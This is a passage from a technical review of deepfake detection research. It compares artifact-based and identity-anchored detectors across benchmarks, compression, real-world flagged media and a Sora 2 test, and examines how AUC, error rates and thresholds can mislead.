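Those averages combine near-perfect scores with scores at chance. After training on InfiniteTalk, a lip-driving generator, OmniAID was 99.2% accurate on SkyReels and 98.1% on Wan, which do the same job. On three of the five pose-driven sets it scored exactly 50.0%, which is what a detector gets by giving every clip the same label. The lip-driven sets also draw on the same two collections of real footage, so OmniAID may have transferred partly because the source material was familiar. The pose-driven sets come from dance videos and full-body photographs, so the 37-point drop can't be attributed to generator shift alone.

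An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence than an AUC of 50% that a detector can't tell real clips from fake ones. If OmniAID gave real dance clips a score of 0.1 and fake ones 0.3, it would rank every pair correctly but still label every clip real at a threshold of 0.5. *HumanForge* doesn't report AUC, so some of the collapse in accuracy could come from a badly placed threshold, which a few labelled examples would fix.

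Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of compression, and here the design is cleaner, because they kept the generator the same and changed only the file:

| Detector | Original | Light compression | Medium | Heavy | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAID | 99.8% | 99.4% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 62.8% |
| Effort | 99.7% | 99.2% | 88.2% | 75.8% | 60.7% |
| ResNet (a basic classifier) | 79.9% | 79.9% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 52.1% |

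The best detectors' scores fell by 24 points under heavy compression and by 37 or more on a new generator. The basic classifier, which had evidently never learned the finest details, lost nothing to compression and ended up scoring higher than both of them. A platform that recompresses every upload might do better with a detector that scores lower in the laboratory.

### Fakes collected from the internet

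Benchmarks like DF26 and HumanForge contain fakes that researchers made. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that detectors do badly on fakes that people circulate. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, flagged as suspicious during 2024. The material came from 88 websites in 52 languages. It is harder than average because people seldom submit a clip whose status is obvious.

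Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, did something similar with political media. They tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social platforms between 2018 and September 2025, most of them at low resolution. The best AUCs in the two studies were as follows:

| Collection | Best academic or government detector, as published | Top commercial tool |
|---|---|---|
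| Flagged videos, 2024 | 63% | 79% |
| Flagged audio, 2024 | 58% | 93% |
| Flagged images, 2024 | 56% | 90% |
| Political videos | 74% | 78% |
| Political images | 75% | 96% |

The academic detectors in Chandra and colleagues' study had scored 87% to 100% on the collections their developers chose. Chandra and colleagues trained them on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. Three audio detectors improved from 43–58% to 88–92%, close to the commercial audio tool. The best video detector improved from 63% to 82%, slightly above the commercial video tool. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mostly from better training data, and these results support this for video and audio.

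No commercial tool reached 90% accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues give as a lower estimate for human analysts. They based that estimate on a second check of about a tenth of the labels, in which two labellers disagreed less than 10% of the time. The check measured agreement between labellers, not their accuracy. The labellers could also search for the original footage and read fact-checks, while the detectors had only the file. The audio scores are also probably too high. Where no source settled whether a recording was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it, so the labels favour fakes that such detectors already catch.

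The political study shows that a commercial detector can have a fairly good AUC and still miss most fakes at its default threshold. Hive, the best of three commercial tools on video, had an AUC of 78% but an accuracy of only 44.5%. The published rates work out to 48 of 141 fakes caught and 29 of 32 real videos passed. A program that called every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, because most of the collection is fake. With only 32 real videos, all the AUCs in this study are rough. Lin and colleagues note that several companies advertise accuracy above 98%, while four of the nine image tools in the study scored below 65%.

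OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, outperformed every specialised detector in the study, scoring 96.6% on images and 85.3% on videos. Lin and colleagues note that paid models of this type can use current information from the internet. A famous fake of a president is likely to have been fact-checked, and a model that finds the fact-check online can identify the fake without finding any trace in the pixels. Fact-checks would not help it identify a fake posted an hour ago.

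At the other extreme, three detectors from a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA scored 29.8%, 42.5% and 57.2% on the political images. The programme has ended, and Lin and colleagues think it likely that nobody maintains the software. This is fair evidence for the premise about slow updating, at least where nobody is paid to do it. By September 2025, commercial companies that maintain their tools had largely kept up on images but not on video.

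*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) gives a more pessimistic view of updating speech detectors. It argues that the remaining differences between real and synthetic speech vary so much with conditions that detectors have little stable signal to learn, and that adding a few more datasets will not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues' improved audio scores don't refute this, because the training and test recordings came from the same year and the same websites. The scores do show that detectors could learn traces in 2024's fake voices from recordings made that year. Ordinary editing obscured some of these traces, and the retrained detectors' accuracy fell by about 18 points when there was music in the background.

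### What the scores measure

A detector can have a perfect AUC and still label every real item as fake. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of a detector that scores all fakes at 0.9 and all real items at 0.8. Its AUC is 100%, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags everything. The operator would need labelled examples of the material to know to move the threshold to 0.85, and that threshold may be wrong for the next batch if it comes from a different camera or website.

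Equal error rates have the same weakness, because the person computing one picks the threshold using the correct labels. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a speech detector that had a low equal error rate on familiar data, and its errors rose sharply when they kept its threshold fixed on unfamiliar data. AUC can also be high while a detector performs poorly at the strict thresholds that a large platform needs, as *TalkingHeadBench* (2025) found with 2,994 recent talking-head fakes.

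Two papers have proposed measures for mixed sources, both called Cross-AUC. *When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) combines the average AUC over several collections with a measure of how far apart the scores of real and fake items lie. In its tests on seven collections, the ordinary average consistently overstated how well detectors did on the pooled collections. *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection* (Luo, Chen and Liu, 2026) instead compares the real items of one collection with the fakes of another, for every such pair. Forensics Adapter, the detector with the best ordinary average, scored 90.5% within collections and 66.5% on its worst pair.

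Luo and colleagues call such drops substantial, but Forensics Adapter's average over all the pairs was still 88.1%, and four of the other detectors improved slightly. The averages hold up because gains on some pairs offset the drops on others. If a detector rates everything in collection A as more likely to be fake than everything in collection B, it will do badly at separating A's real videos from B's fakes, and unusually well at separating B's real videos from A's fakes. A fact-checker whose readers send in the first combination will get only the poor results.

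AUC alone also can't show whether a detector rated fake items as too real or real items as too fake, because, as Yermakov and colleagues point out, every misordered pair contains one of each. For example, DeepFakesON-Phys, which looks for a pulse in the skin, had an AUC of 99.9% on a 2020 collection of face swaps. When *PulseGuard* (2026) reran it on newer talking-face fakes, it scored 57.6%. The paper's proposed explanation is that a face swap partly preserves the pulse of the person in the original recording, while a talking-face generator produces a different signal.

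*Pulse or Provenance?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that such detectors depend on a pulse at all. It applied a common pulse-extraction method to people's faces and to the background behind them, where no blood flows. For fakes made with the face-swap program SimSwap, the face gave an AUC of 100% and the background gave 95%. Detectors trained on Celeb-DF++ also labelled at least 99% of the real videos in FaceForensics++ as fake, because they had learned to recognise where a video came from. The drop to 57.6% may therefore have little to do with a pulse.

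Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, looked for a similar problem in the benchmarks themselves. They took large general-purpose models for images, video or speech, none trained on labelled fakes, and trained only a linear classifier on their features, as UnivFD does with CLIP. The video classifier was trained on real clips and fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. Across 31 generators, its average AUC was 88.5%, against 89.8% for the best purpose-built detector on that benchmark. On Celeb-DF++, the corresponding AUCs were 79.7% and 83.0%.

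Pagon and colleagues infer that scores on these benchmarks depend more on a general grasp of images and video than on forensic skill. Their results somewhat overstate how well the simple method works, because they report whichever of each large model's dozens of layers did best on the test itself. On Celeb-DF++, layer 6 scored 79.7% and layer 11 scored 48.3%, and someone without the test labels wouldn't have known which to use. The finding still seems sound, and it allows a more hopeful reading than theirs. If a model not built for forensics already separates real video from the output of 30 unfamiliar generators, then the two still differ in ways that are not especially subtle. The hardest cases were Wan at 63.0%, Pika at 66.0% and Luma at 69.6%.

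The audit can't establish whether the differences come from generation, because a linear classifier will use differences in source footage or file processing just as readily. Pagon and colleagues also found that generators were easier to detect when their output lay close to the training fakes in the model's feature space. A benchmark with many similar generators therefore contains fewer independent tests than the number of generators suggests.

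### Telling the causes of failure apart

A detector may fail on a new clip because of generator shift, because compression or resizing has damaged the traces, or because the generator left no usable traces. More recent training data fixes generator shift, and training on degraded files may help with compression, but nothing helps if the generator left no traces to find.

Retraining a detector on recent fakes tests whether generator shift caused its failure. If the detector recovers, the fakes contained detectable traces all along. This test suggests that shift explains most of the failure on Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 in DF26. Chandra and colleagues found a similar result with clips from the open internet. Two video detectors were 21.3 points less accurate on clips that appeared to come from newer generators than on other clips, and retraining cut the gap to 5.4 points. But on clips in which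 someone had altered an object or a body but not the face, the gap grew from 17.4 to 35.5 points after retraining, probably because these detectors mainly analyze faces.

Measuring the effect of compression requires holding the generator constant. Xu and colleagues did this, so the 24-point loss they found clearly came from compressing the files. But they tested the same detectors and did not train new ones on compressed video, so their result doesn't show whether heavy compression destroyed the traces or only made them unfamiliar to the detectors. Lin and colleagues blurred, rotated and recompressed the files in the political study, and most scores hardly changed. Those files had already been through social media, though, and may have had few traces left to lose, so the study doesn't settle the question.

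Showing that traces are gone is much harder than showing that they exist, because a failed detector may simply be a bad one. Yermakov and colleagues' detector reached an AUC of 95.8% on DF26 without training on any of the dataset's generators. By the bound given earlier, the total variation distance between DF26's real and fake clips is therefore at least about 0.7. Some of that distance may come from how the files were encoded, but even with a generous allowance for encoding, these generators are far from the point where detection becomes impossible.

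No detector in these studies failed on a generator's clean output after training on plenty of it. The nearest candidate is Kling 3.0, on which detectors scored about 70% or lower whichever of three open-source generators supplied their training clips. Shykula and colleagues couldn't train on Kling's own clips because the terms of the platform that supplied them forbid it. Xu and colleagues did train on Kling output, apparently from an earlier version, and both of their best detectors were then 100% accurate on new clips from the same set. That makes it more likely that Kling 3.0 leaves traces that the three open-source generators don't, although the set had its own source footage, so the detectors could also have reached 100% through a shortcut.

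## How identity-anchored detection works

Most identity-anchored detectors avoid generator shift by training only on recordings of real people, from which they learn how faces, movements or voices differ from person to person. Better fakes affect likeness matching and person-of-interest authentication in opposite ways, though people often treat the two as the same task.

### Finding a likeness and authenticating it

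In likeness matching, a program turns an enrolled person's face or voice into a biometric template and does the same for every face or voice in an upload. It reports uploads whose similarity to the enrolled template exceeds a threshold. A high score means the upload probably shows the enrolled person, and genuine recordings tend to score highest. YouTube warns people who use its likeness detection that the results may include real footage of them, so they have to review the matches themselves.

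POI authentication, by contrast, flags media with low similarity to the reference set. In *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues (2022) test whether the person shown is the POI instead of whether the video is real or fake. A comedian made up to look like the POI should therefore fail the test, even though no generator was involved. A real speech by the POI should pass even if its caption is false.

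Suppose matching and authentication used the same similarity score from 0 to 1, with matching reporting everything above 0.5 and authentication rejecting everything below 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). Matching would miss a crude face swap that scored 0.4. It would find a better one that scored 0.65, and authentication would reject it. Matching would find an excellent one that scored 0.85 even more reliably, but authentication would accept it as genuine. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025) also note in *Guard Me If You Know Me* that forged faces can be similar enough to real ones to challenge ordinary face recognition, although they don't measure how often this happens.

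The solution is to authenticate a different trait from the one used in the search. In a face swap or a reenactment, the face looks like the protected person but the movements come from somebody else. A generator can copy the face more accurately without making the movements any more like the real person's, so many POI methods measure how people move or speak. That advantage lasts only while generators ignore personal habits, and *Avatar Fingerprinting for Authorized Use of Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* already mentions models that aim to preserve the speaking style of the person shown. Such models need training on that person, which is probably not much of an obstacle when the target is a head of state with years of speeches online.

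### Modelling one person at a time

In 2019 Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, modeled how each of five American politicians moves while talking. A tracking program measured the strength of 16 facial movements in every frame, such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. The team left out blinking because it did not distinguish people well enough. They added the head's tilt up or down and to the side, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips, for 20 measurements in all. They ignored head turns to the left and right because these depend on whether the speaker is addressing one person or a crowd.

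They then took ten-second clips and computed the correlation between every pair of measurements. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and is close to 1 if, for example, the speaker's eyebrows rise whenever the head tilts back, close to −1 if they fall, and near 0 if the two movements are unrelated. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so 190 numbers describe each clip. The team used these numbers to train a one-class model for each politician, which draws a boundary around genuine clips and treats anything outside it as suspect.

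Agarwal and colleagues expected fakes to break these correlations because an impersonator controls the expressions in a face swap or reenactment, and the mouth no longer moves in step with the rest of the face in a lip-sync fake. The measurements are also coarse enough to survive resizing and compression.

The method needs a lot of footage. The usable speech ranged from 2.2 hours for Elizabeth Warren to 12.5 hours for Barack Obama. Warren's footage was cut into 31,713 clips, but each started only five frames after the last, so consecutive clips shared 295 of their 300 frames and gave the model much less variety than 31,713 separate clips would have. All the footage came from formal settings such as weekly addresses and interviews, so a model trained on it might reject a genuine video of the same politician joking at a family dinner. Agarwal and colleagues describe a person's expressions and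 movements as "distinct (but probably not unique)".

In 2022 Boháček and Farid added gestures and voice to the facial measurements, so a forger has more habits to reproduce. These early methods need a customised model of each individual. Norman and Farid call this the drawback of identity-based techniques in general, but other researchers had already removed the need by 2020.

### Learning identity from many people

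Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues (2020), in *ID-Reveal*, trained one network on real videos of many speakers. The network turns each stretch of video into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves embeddings from different videos of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. With enough speakers, the network learns to distinguish people it has never seen, so protecting someone new requires no retraining. To check a suspect video, the operator computes embeddings for it and for the reference videos, and accepts it if the smallest distance between the two sets is below a fixed threshold.

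A network trained in this way might learn to recognise people by the shape of their faces, which a good fake copies. ID-Reveal therefore includes a second network that produces forgeries during training. It combines one person's average face with another person's expressions, and is trained to make the first network accept the result as the person whose face it used. It works on each frame separately, so it can change how a face looks but not how it moves over time. Learning to reject these forgeries pushes the first network towards using movement. The forgeries are lists of facial measurements, not videos, so ID-Reveal never trains on the output of an actual deepfake generator.

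POI-Forensics, which Cozzolino and colleagues introduced in 2022, analyzes sound as well as the face. One network takes 25 images of the face from a three-second segment, another takes the segment's audio, and each produces 256 numbers. The reference set has at least ten videos of about 30 seconds each, or 100 segments. For each suspect segment, the program finds the most similar reference segment by face, by voice, and by both together, then keeps the lowest of the three similarity scores. It can therefore flag a cloned voice over a genuine face based on the voice alone.

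Keeping the lowest result also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the three comparisons wrongly rejected 10% of genuine segments and their errors were independent, 27% of genuine segments would fail at least one comparison. The real rate would be lower, because the third comparison combines the other two and their errors surely overlap. The operator would still have to set a more lenient threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 10%.

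A program can also compare voices alone, using speaker verification. It stores an embedding of a person's genuine speech at enrolment and later compares new speech with it. *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification* (2022) applies the audio half of POI-Forensics to fake voices this way. Gerstner's *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) does the same with TitaNet, a speaker verification model trained without synthetic speech. TitaNet separates current clones from real speech well, but Gerstner also finds that its embeddings reflect how a voice sounds more than how the person talks. Cloning programs are designed to copy that sound, so a good enough clone should pass, which is also the problem with the single similarity score for faces.

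### MOTIF step by step

MOTIF, a method by Affatato and colleagues, uses video without sound and trains only on real footage. It first fits a three-dimensional face model to every frame. The model, built from aligned scans of many real faces, describes a new face by how much of each typical variation it contains. The fit gives 150 numbers per frame: 80 for the shape of the face, 64 for its expression, three for the rotation of the head and three for its position. MOTIF does not use the pixels after this step, so it loses skin texture and most generator traces.

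The program then cuts the video into windows of 75 frames, or three seconds at 25 frames a second, each overlapping the previous one by half. An encoder turns the 75 × 150 = 11,250 numbers of each window into an embedding of 192. Affatato and colleagues trained it on interview footage of more than 5,000 people, none of whom appeared in the later tests. If *s*(*a*, *j*) is the similarity between windows *a* and *j* of the same person, the penalty for that pair is

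−log [ exp(*s*(*a*, *j*)/0.1) / Σ exp(*s*(*a*, *m*)/0.1) ],

where the sum runs over every other window *m* in the training batch. The penalty is small when *j* is much more similar to *a* than other people's windows are. Dividing by 0.1 sharpens the contrast, since a lead of 0.1 in similarity makes a window's term about 2.7 times as large. Most of the same-person pairs come from different videos, so the encoder cannot do well merely by recognising a room or a camera angle.

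A second encoder handles the lips, because a lip-sync fake leaves the rest of the face unchanged. It receives the positions of 968 points on the reconstructed lips, minus each point's average position over the window. This removes the resting shape of the lips and leaves their movement.

To enrol a person, the program computes embeddings for every window of the reference set. It then rescales them so that features that stay nearly constant across the person's genuine videos count for more than features that vary a lot. The similarity score *S* is the highest similarity between any window of the suspect clip and any window of the reference set.

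Taking the highest value means a single convincing window is enough for a high score, so a long clip with only a few fake sentences might pass because of its genuine parts. POI-Forensics averages over a clip's segments instead, so one convincing segment affects the score less.

The last step adjusts for how consistent the person is. The program treats each reference video in turn as if it were the suspect and compares it with the remaining reference videos. The mean of these scores is μ and their standard deviation is σ. The final score is

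*z* = (*S* − μ)/σ.

A *z* of −2 means the clip's similarity is below the person's average by twice that person's typical variation. MOTIF computes *z* separately for the face and the mouth and averages the two.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A minister's genuine videos have a mean score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.04 for the face, and 0.70 and 0.05 for the mouth. Three new clips arrive:

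| Clip | *S*, face | *z*, face | *S*, mouth | *z*, mouth | Average *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech | 0.78 | −0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Reenactment | 0.64 | −4.00 | 0.55 | −3.00 | −3.50 |
| Lip-sync | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −2.00 | −0.88 |

The operator still needs a threshold. Cozzolino and colleagues set theirs for POI-Forensics by assuming that genuine scores follow a bell curve and accepting a 10% false-alarm rate, which corresponds to *z* = −1.28. At that threshold the real speech passes and the reenactment fails by a wide margin. The lip-sync fake also passes, because its normal face score offsets its poor mouth score in the average. An average of two scores varies less than either score alone, so the threshold should be higher, but it would rise only to −0.91 even if the two scores were unrelated. Using the lower of the two scores, as POI-Forensics does with its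 three scores, would catch this fake but would also cause more false alarms.

If the minister were less consistent, with a σ of 0.08 for the face, the reenactment's face score would be −2 instead of −4. People who vary a lot between appearances are therefore harder to protect. A small reference set also makes the estimate of σ unreliable. With ten videos, it is typically off by nearly a quarter if the scores follow a bell curve.

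How a person's face moves over time adds only a little to MOTIF's accuracy. When Affatato and colleagues retrained the face encoder on parts of its input, shape alone gave an average AUC of 90.4%, against 90.6% for all 150 numbers. Leaving shape out lowered the AUC by only 0.9 points, so the different groups of numbers evidently duplicate each other. Replacing each changing sequence with its average over the clip lowered the AUC by between 0.9 and 1.6 points. This matters for the premise that identity signals do not depend on the generator, because a generator could copy the average geometry of a face without learning how the person moves.

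The face model separates shape from movement imperfectly. It is fitted to each frame independently, so a smile can change the numbers meant to describe the bones beneath it. Affatato and colleagues suspect that the shape numbers therefore include some of the expression.

### ExposeAnyone and the ratio of two errors

*ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) avoids that mixing by using one fixed face shape for each protected person, so that only expression and jaw movement can reveal a fake. Letting the fitted shape change from frame to frame lowered the detector's AUC on one collection from 93.5% to 46.8%, no better than guessing.

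The researchers built their method on predicting how a person's face moves when they speak. They collected 445 hours of people talking or singing and reduced each frame to 53 numbers, 50 for expression and three for the jaw. They added random noise to sequences of these numbers and trained a diffusion model to estimate the noise from the noisy sequence and the speech. The model can separate noise from real movement only if it has learned how faces usually move, so its error measures how unusual a sequence is.

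To protect someone, the operator leaves this general model unchanged and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter, on genuine videos of that person. The adapter has 528,384 adjustable values, and training it on eight videos takes at most 15 minutes. The model should then make smaller errors on that person's expressions than it did before. The score for a suspect clip is

*A* = (error with the adapter) / (error without the adapter).

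A low ratio means that knowing the person helped, as it should if the clip is genuine. The error with the adapter would not be enough by itself, because some clips are harder to predict than others, whoever is speaking. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Clip | Error without adapter | Error with adapter | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, calm interview | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.90 |
| Genuine, heated debate | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
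| Fake, calm interview | 0.040 | 0.042 | 1.05 |

The fake interview has a lower error with the adapter (0.042) than the real debate (0.090), so that error alone would make the fake seem more genuine. The ratio, however, is similar for the two real clips and different for the fake.

Shiohara and colleagues set the threshold from eight further genuine videos of the person, at one, two or three standard deviations above the mean. The idea is the same as in MOTIF, except that here a high score is suspicious. The program repeats its prediction at 60 noise levels, with 64 random samples at each, and takes about 46 seconds to process an eight-second clip on a powerful graphics processor. This is far too slow for scanning every upload to a large platform, but reasonable for checking a clip that someone already suspects.

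The speech contributes less than you would expect from the design. Withholding the audio during testing lowered the average AUC by only 1.5 points. The adapter probably learns the person's usual range of expressions more than a precise link between sounds and movements. If so, a forger would have to reproduce that range, which is harder than matching the lips to the words but may be possible.

### Comparing appearance and training on fakes

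Some identity methods rely on a face's appearance. *CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-dimensional face model to flatten the colours of a face into a map, where the tip of the nose is always in the same place whatever the pose. A network trained only on real videos learns to fill in the missing parts of maps that have been half hidden, and to group maps of the same person. To check a clip, the program compares the clip's maps with those from the reference set, and can show an investigator which parts of the face deviate most. CUPID may be more vulnerable than ExposeAnyone to better generators, because generators copy appearance most directly.

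VIPGuard, the system in *Guard Me If You Know Me*, works on still images. Lin and colleagues trained a multimodal language model to describe facial features such as face shape and skin condition, and then to compare two faces in detail. For each protected person, the system learns a compact code from 20 to 40 genuine photographs and fakes of the same person. It gives its verdict with a written explanation. It learned to do this from explanations that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote from lists of facial features and similarity scores. A fluent explanation therefore does not prove that the features it names determined the verdict.

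VIPGuard trains partly on fakes, so it may learn traces of the generators that made them. The same concern applies to Referee, a method by Boo and colleagues that uses a single genuine reference clip, which can be as short as one second. Its training labels treat every forgery as a different person from the one in the reference clip. This makes sense for a face swap but is odd for a lip-sync fake, where almost the whole face still belongs to the right person. The network can fit these labels by detecting signs of alteration instead of comparing identities. In a test on the dataset it had trained on, removing the reference-based part lowered its AUC only from 99.7% to 99.3%. This suggests that Referee can detect familiar fakes very well without comparing identities, though it may depend more on the reference when the fakes are unfamiliar.

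Norman and Farid's detector compares a video only with itself, so it is not identity-anchored. A face-recognition network turns the face in each frame into 512 numbers. Nine statistics, including the mean and the spread, summarise the similarities between all pairs of frames (about 12.5 million pairs in a 5,000-frame video). A classifier trained on real and fake videos uses these statistics to classify the video as real or fake. That training makes the method vulnerable to generator shift. Its accuracy was 48.3% on a collection of face swaps it had not been trained on, and 99.1% after retraining on that collection.

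### Who is driving the avatar?

Avatar fingerprinting tries to identify whose movements animate a video already known to be synthetic. For example, a video-call service could save bandwidth by sending one picture of the caller and then only a compact description of their movements, which the recipient's computer would use to animate the picture. The resulting video would be synthetic even if the caller were honest, but an impostor could send their own movements with somebody else's picture.

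Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* that an avatar's face and artifacts are the same whoever is driving it, so only the movement can distinguish the owner from an impostor.

Prashnani and colleagues introduced the task and a dataset of more than 650,000 synthetic videos of 161 people. In some videos people drive their own faces, and in others someone else's. The detector tracks points on the face and learns embeddings that place videos with the same driver close together, whichever face they show. Unlike in POI authentication, the reference videos can be synthetic, as long as the authorised person drove them.

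Chapariniya and colleagues remove appearance by subtracting a network's description of each frame from its description of the next. If the description of frame *t* is roughly *a* + *m*ₜ, where *a* is the face's unchanging appearance and *m*ₜ is its movement at that moment, the subtraction cancels *a* and leaves *m*ₜ₊₁ − *m*ₜ. The cancellation is exact only if appearance and movement add together in this way, which isn't guaranteed inside a neural network.

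Gerstner extended the task to voices by using software to convert recordings of each of 46 people into the voices of all 46. TitaNet initially grouped recordings by the voice one hears, so Gerstner retrained it to group them by the original speaker, using habits of speech that survive the conversion. Generators that impose the owner's style on the result would erase some of those habits. If an avatar speaks from a typed script, there is no driver to identify, so the owner would have to show in some other way that they approved the words.

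## How identity-anchored detectors hold up against newer fakes

The most direct way to compare identity-anchored and artifact-based detectors is to run both on the same videos, as Affatato and colleagues did when they tested MOTIF. They used four collections of fakes and compared MOTIF with two older identity methods and four artifact detectors. They then re-encoded every video heavily, to imitate what a video-sharing platform does to an upload, and repeated the test. The average AUCs were:

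| Detector | Kind | Original files | Heavily compressed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | Artifact | 95.2% | 70.4% | 24.8 |
| RealForensics | Artifact | 91.4% | 69.6% | 21.8 |
| MOTIF | Identity | 90.8% | 86.2% | 4.6 |
| FTCN | Artifact | 88.9% | 60.6% | 28.3 |
| Seferbekov's model | Artifact | 85.0% | 61.7% | 23.3 |
| ID-Reveal | Identity | 80.1% | 77.0% | 3.1 |
| POI-Forensics | Identity | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 |

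LipForensics did best on the original files, 4.4 points ahead of MOTIF. Compression lowered the scores of the four artifact detectors by 24.6 points on average and MOTIF's by only 4.6, which put MOTIF first. This fits how the detectors work, since artifact detectors need fine traces that heavy compression largely destroys, whereas MOTIF discards the pixels once it has fitted its face model.

The comparison is a little unfair to both sides. The artifact detectors date from 2020 to 2022, so a newer one might cope better with compression, but they were also trained on labelled fakes, while MOTIF was not. POI-Forensics can use a speaker's voice, but Affatato and colleagues ran it without audio to match MOTIF. None of the fakes came from a current text-to-video system. In another experiment in the same paper, MOTIF's combination of face and mouth encoders averaged 93.1% on the original files,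 so a gap of two or three points between detectors probably means little.

### Which fakes MOTIF catches

The averages hide large differences between kinds of fake. Of the four collections, DeepSpeak has the most recent generators, including LivePortrait for reenactment and LatentSync for lip-sync. The table compares MOTIF's AUC on DeepSpeak with that of whichever artifact detector did best on each kind of fake:

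| Kind of fake | Original: best artifact detector | Original: MOTIF | Compressed: best artifact detector | Compressed: MOTIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 88.7% | 99.4% | 61.1% | 98.8% |
| Reenactment | 93.7% | 88.0% | 60.6% | 76.5% |
| Lip-sync | 97.8% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 71.5% |

MOTIF far outperforms the artifact detectors on face swaps, where compression barely affects it. On lip-sync fakes, the best of the four artifact detectors outperforms MOTIF even after compression. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results favors the artifact detectors, but two of the four beat MOTIF on compressed lip-sync fakes. In this collection, the common belief that identity checks withstand compression better holds for face swaps and reenactments but not for lip-sync fakes.

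MOTIF's average loss of 4.6 points also understates the effect of compression on newer fakes. One of the four collections, DF-TIMIT, contains old face swaps on which MOTIF scored 100% with or without compression, which lowers the average loss. On DeepSpeak as a whole, compression reduced MOTIF's score from 89.4% to 78.0%.

Its lip-sync scores on original files range from 63.7% on the collection FakeAVCeleb to 97.2% on KoDF, a collection of Korean speakers. POI-Forensics scored 52.8% and 80.9% on the same two collections. The same program, Wav2Lip, made the lip-sync fakes in both, so the gap more likely comes from the recordings than from the generator. FakeAVCeleb consists of small clips from celebrity interviews, while KoDF's videos are high-definition, and Shiohara and colleagues point out that KoDF shows each person in a single scene. A person filmed in the same setting every time varies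 little between genuine clips, so even a slight oddity stands out. A politician who speaks in parliament, on television and at rallies would be harder to protect than KoDF's score suggests.

MOTIF generally does as well on newer fakes as on older ones, as expected if identity signals do not depend on the generator. It scored 89.7% on KoDF's reenactments, which came from a 2019 program, and 88.0% on DeepSpeak's newer ones. On face swaps, it scored 90.8% on the older FakeAVCeleb and 99.4% on DeepSpeak. The people and recordings also differed between datasets, so this is weaker evidence than a test on the same people would be, but MOTIF showed no sign of the steep decline that artifact detectors showed on DF26.

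### Shrinking, thresholds and unfamiliar faces

Affatato and colleagues tested CUPID, their method based on facial appearance, on the same four collections. They left out lip-sync videos because those fakes leave most identity cues unchanged. Compression lowered CUPID's average AUC from 89.3% to 86.1%, while the artifact detectors lost about 24 points. CUPID's drop was again larger on DeepSpeak, from 88.1% to 79.2%. Shrinking the videos to as little as a tenth of their original width and height lowered CUPID's scores gradually, whereas POI-Forensics' scores dropped abruptly at sizes that differed between collections.

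These tests compute a separate AUC for each person, which assumes that the operator can tune the detector to everyone it protects. A service with thousands of enrolled people may prefer one threshold for all of them. Affatato and colleagues measured the effect of sharing a threshold using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real videos passed. When they used one threshold per collection instead of one per person, balanced accuracy fell from 88.3% to 83.0% for CUPID and from 82.7% to 75.7% for POI-Forensics. The team chose all these thresholds to give the best results on the test videos, so an operator who had to choose in advance would do worse.

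Shiohara and colleagues set ExposeAnyone's threshold in advance, testing it at one, two and three standard deviations above the person's mean score. Its accuracy on KoDF was 89.7%, 90.9% and 86.4% respectively. Two recent artifact detectors were each about 87% accurate at their default thresholds, so ExposeAnyone's advantage was at most four points. If genuine videos' scores follow a bell curve, the two-standard-deviation threshold wrongly flags about 2.3% of those videos. Since the test was evenly split between real and fake videos, 90.9% accuracy would then mean that ExposeAnyone missed about 16% of the fakes.

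KoDF was the one collection on which CUPID did worse than POI-Forensics (78.9% against 83.5%). Affatato and colleagues suspect this is because they trained CUPID on VoxCeleb2, a collection of interviews that contains few Koreans. Results from ExposeAnyone partly support this. It scored 87.7% on KoDF when trained on VoxCeleb2 alone, and 95.3% when trained on more data in a wider range of languages. But MOTIF was also trained only on VoxCeleb2 and scored 94.8%, so the training data can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar faces may also cause more errors in a method that depends on appearance than in one that depends on geometry. An operator should check that a detector works for the people it is meant to protect before relying on its average score.

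### Fully generated video: the Sora 2 test

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 has a feature called Cameo that lets people allow others to generate videos of them. Shiohara and colleagues used it to test detectors on fully generated videos of three real people who had made their Cameos public: the YouTuber iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They took 12 real eight-second clips of each person, 36 in all, used software to describe the scene and transcribe the speech, and then used Sora 2 to generate a matching fake of each clip.

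| Detector | Kind | iJustine | Cuban | Altman | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExposeAnyone | Identity | 98.6% | 84.7% | 100% | 94.4% |
| ID-Reveal | Identity | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75.7% | 81.0% |
| B-Free | Artifact | 66.0% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.3% |
| Effort | Artifact | 85.4% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 67.8% |
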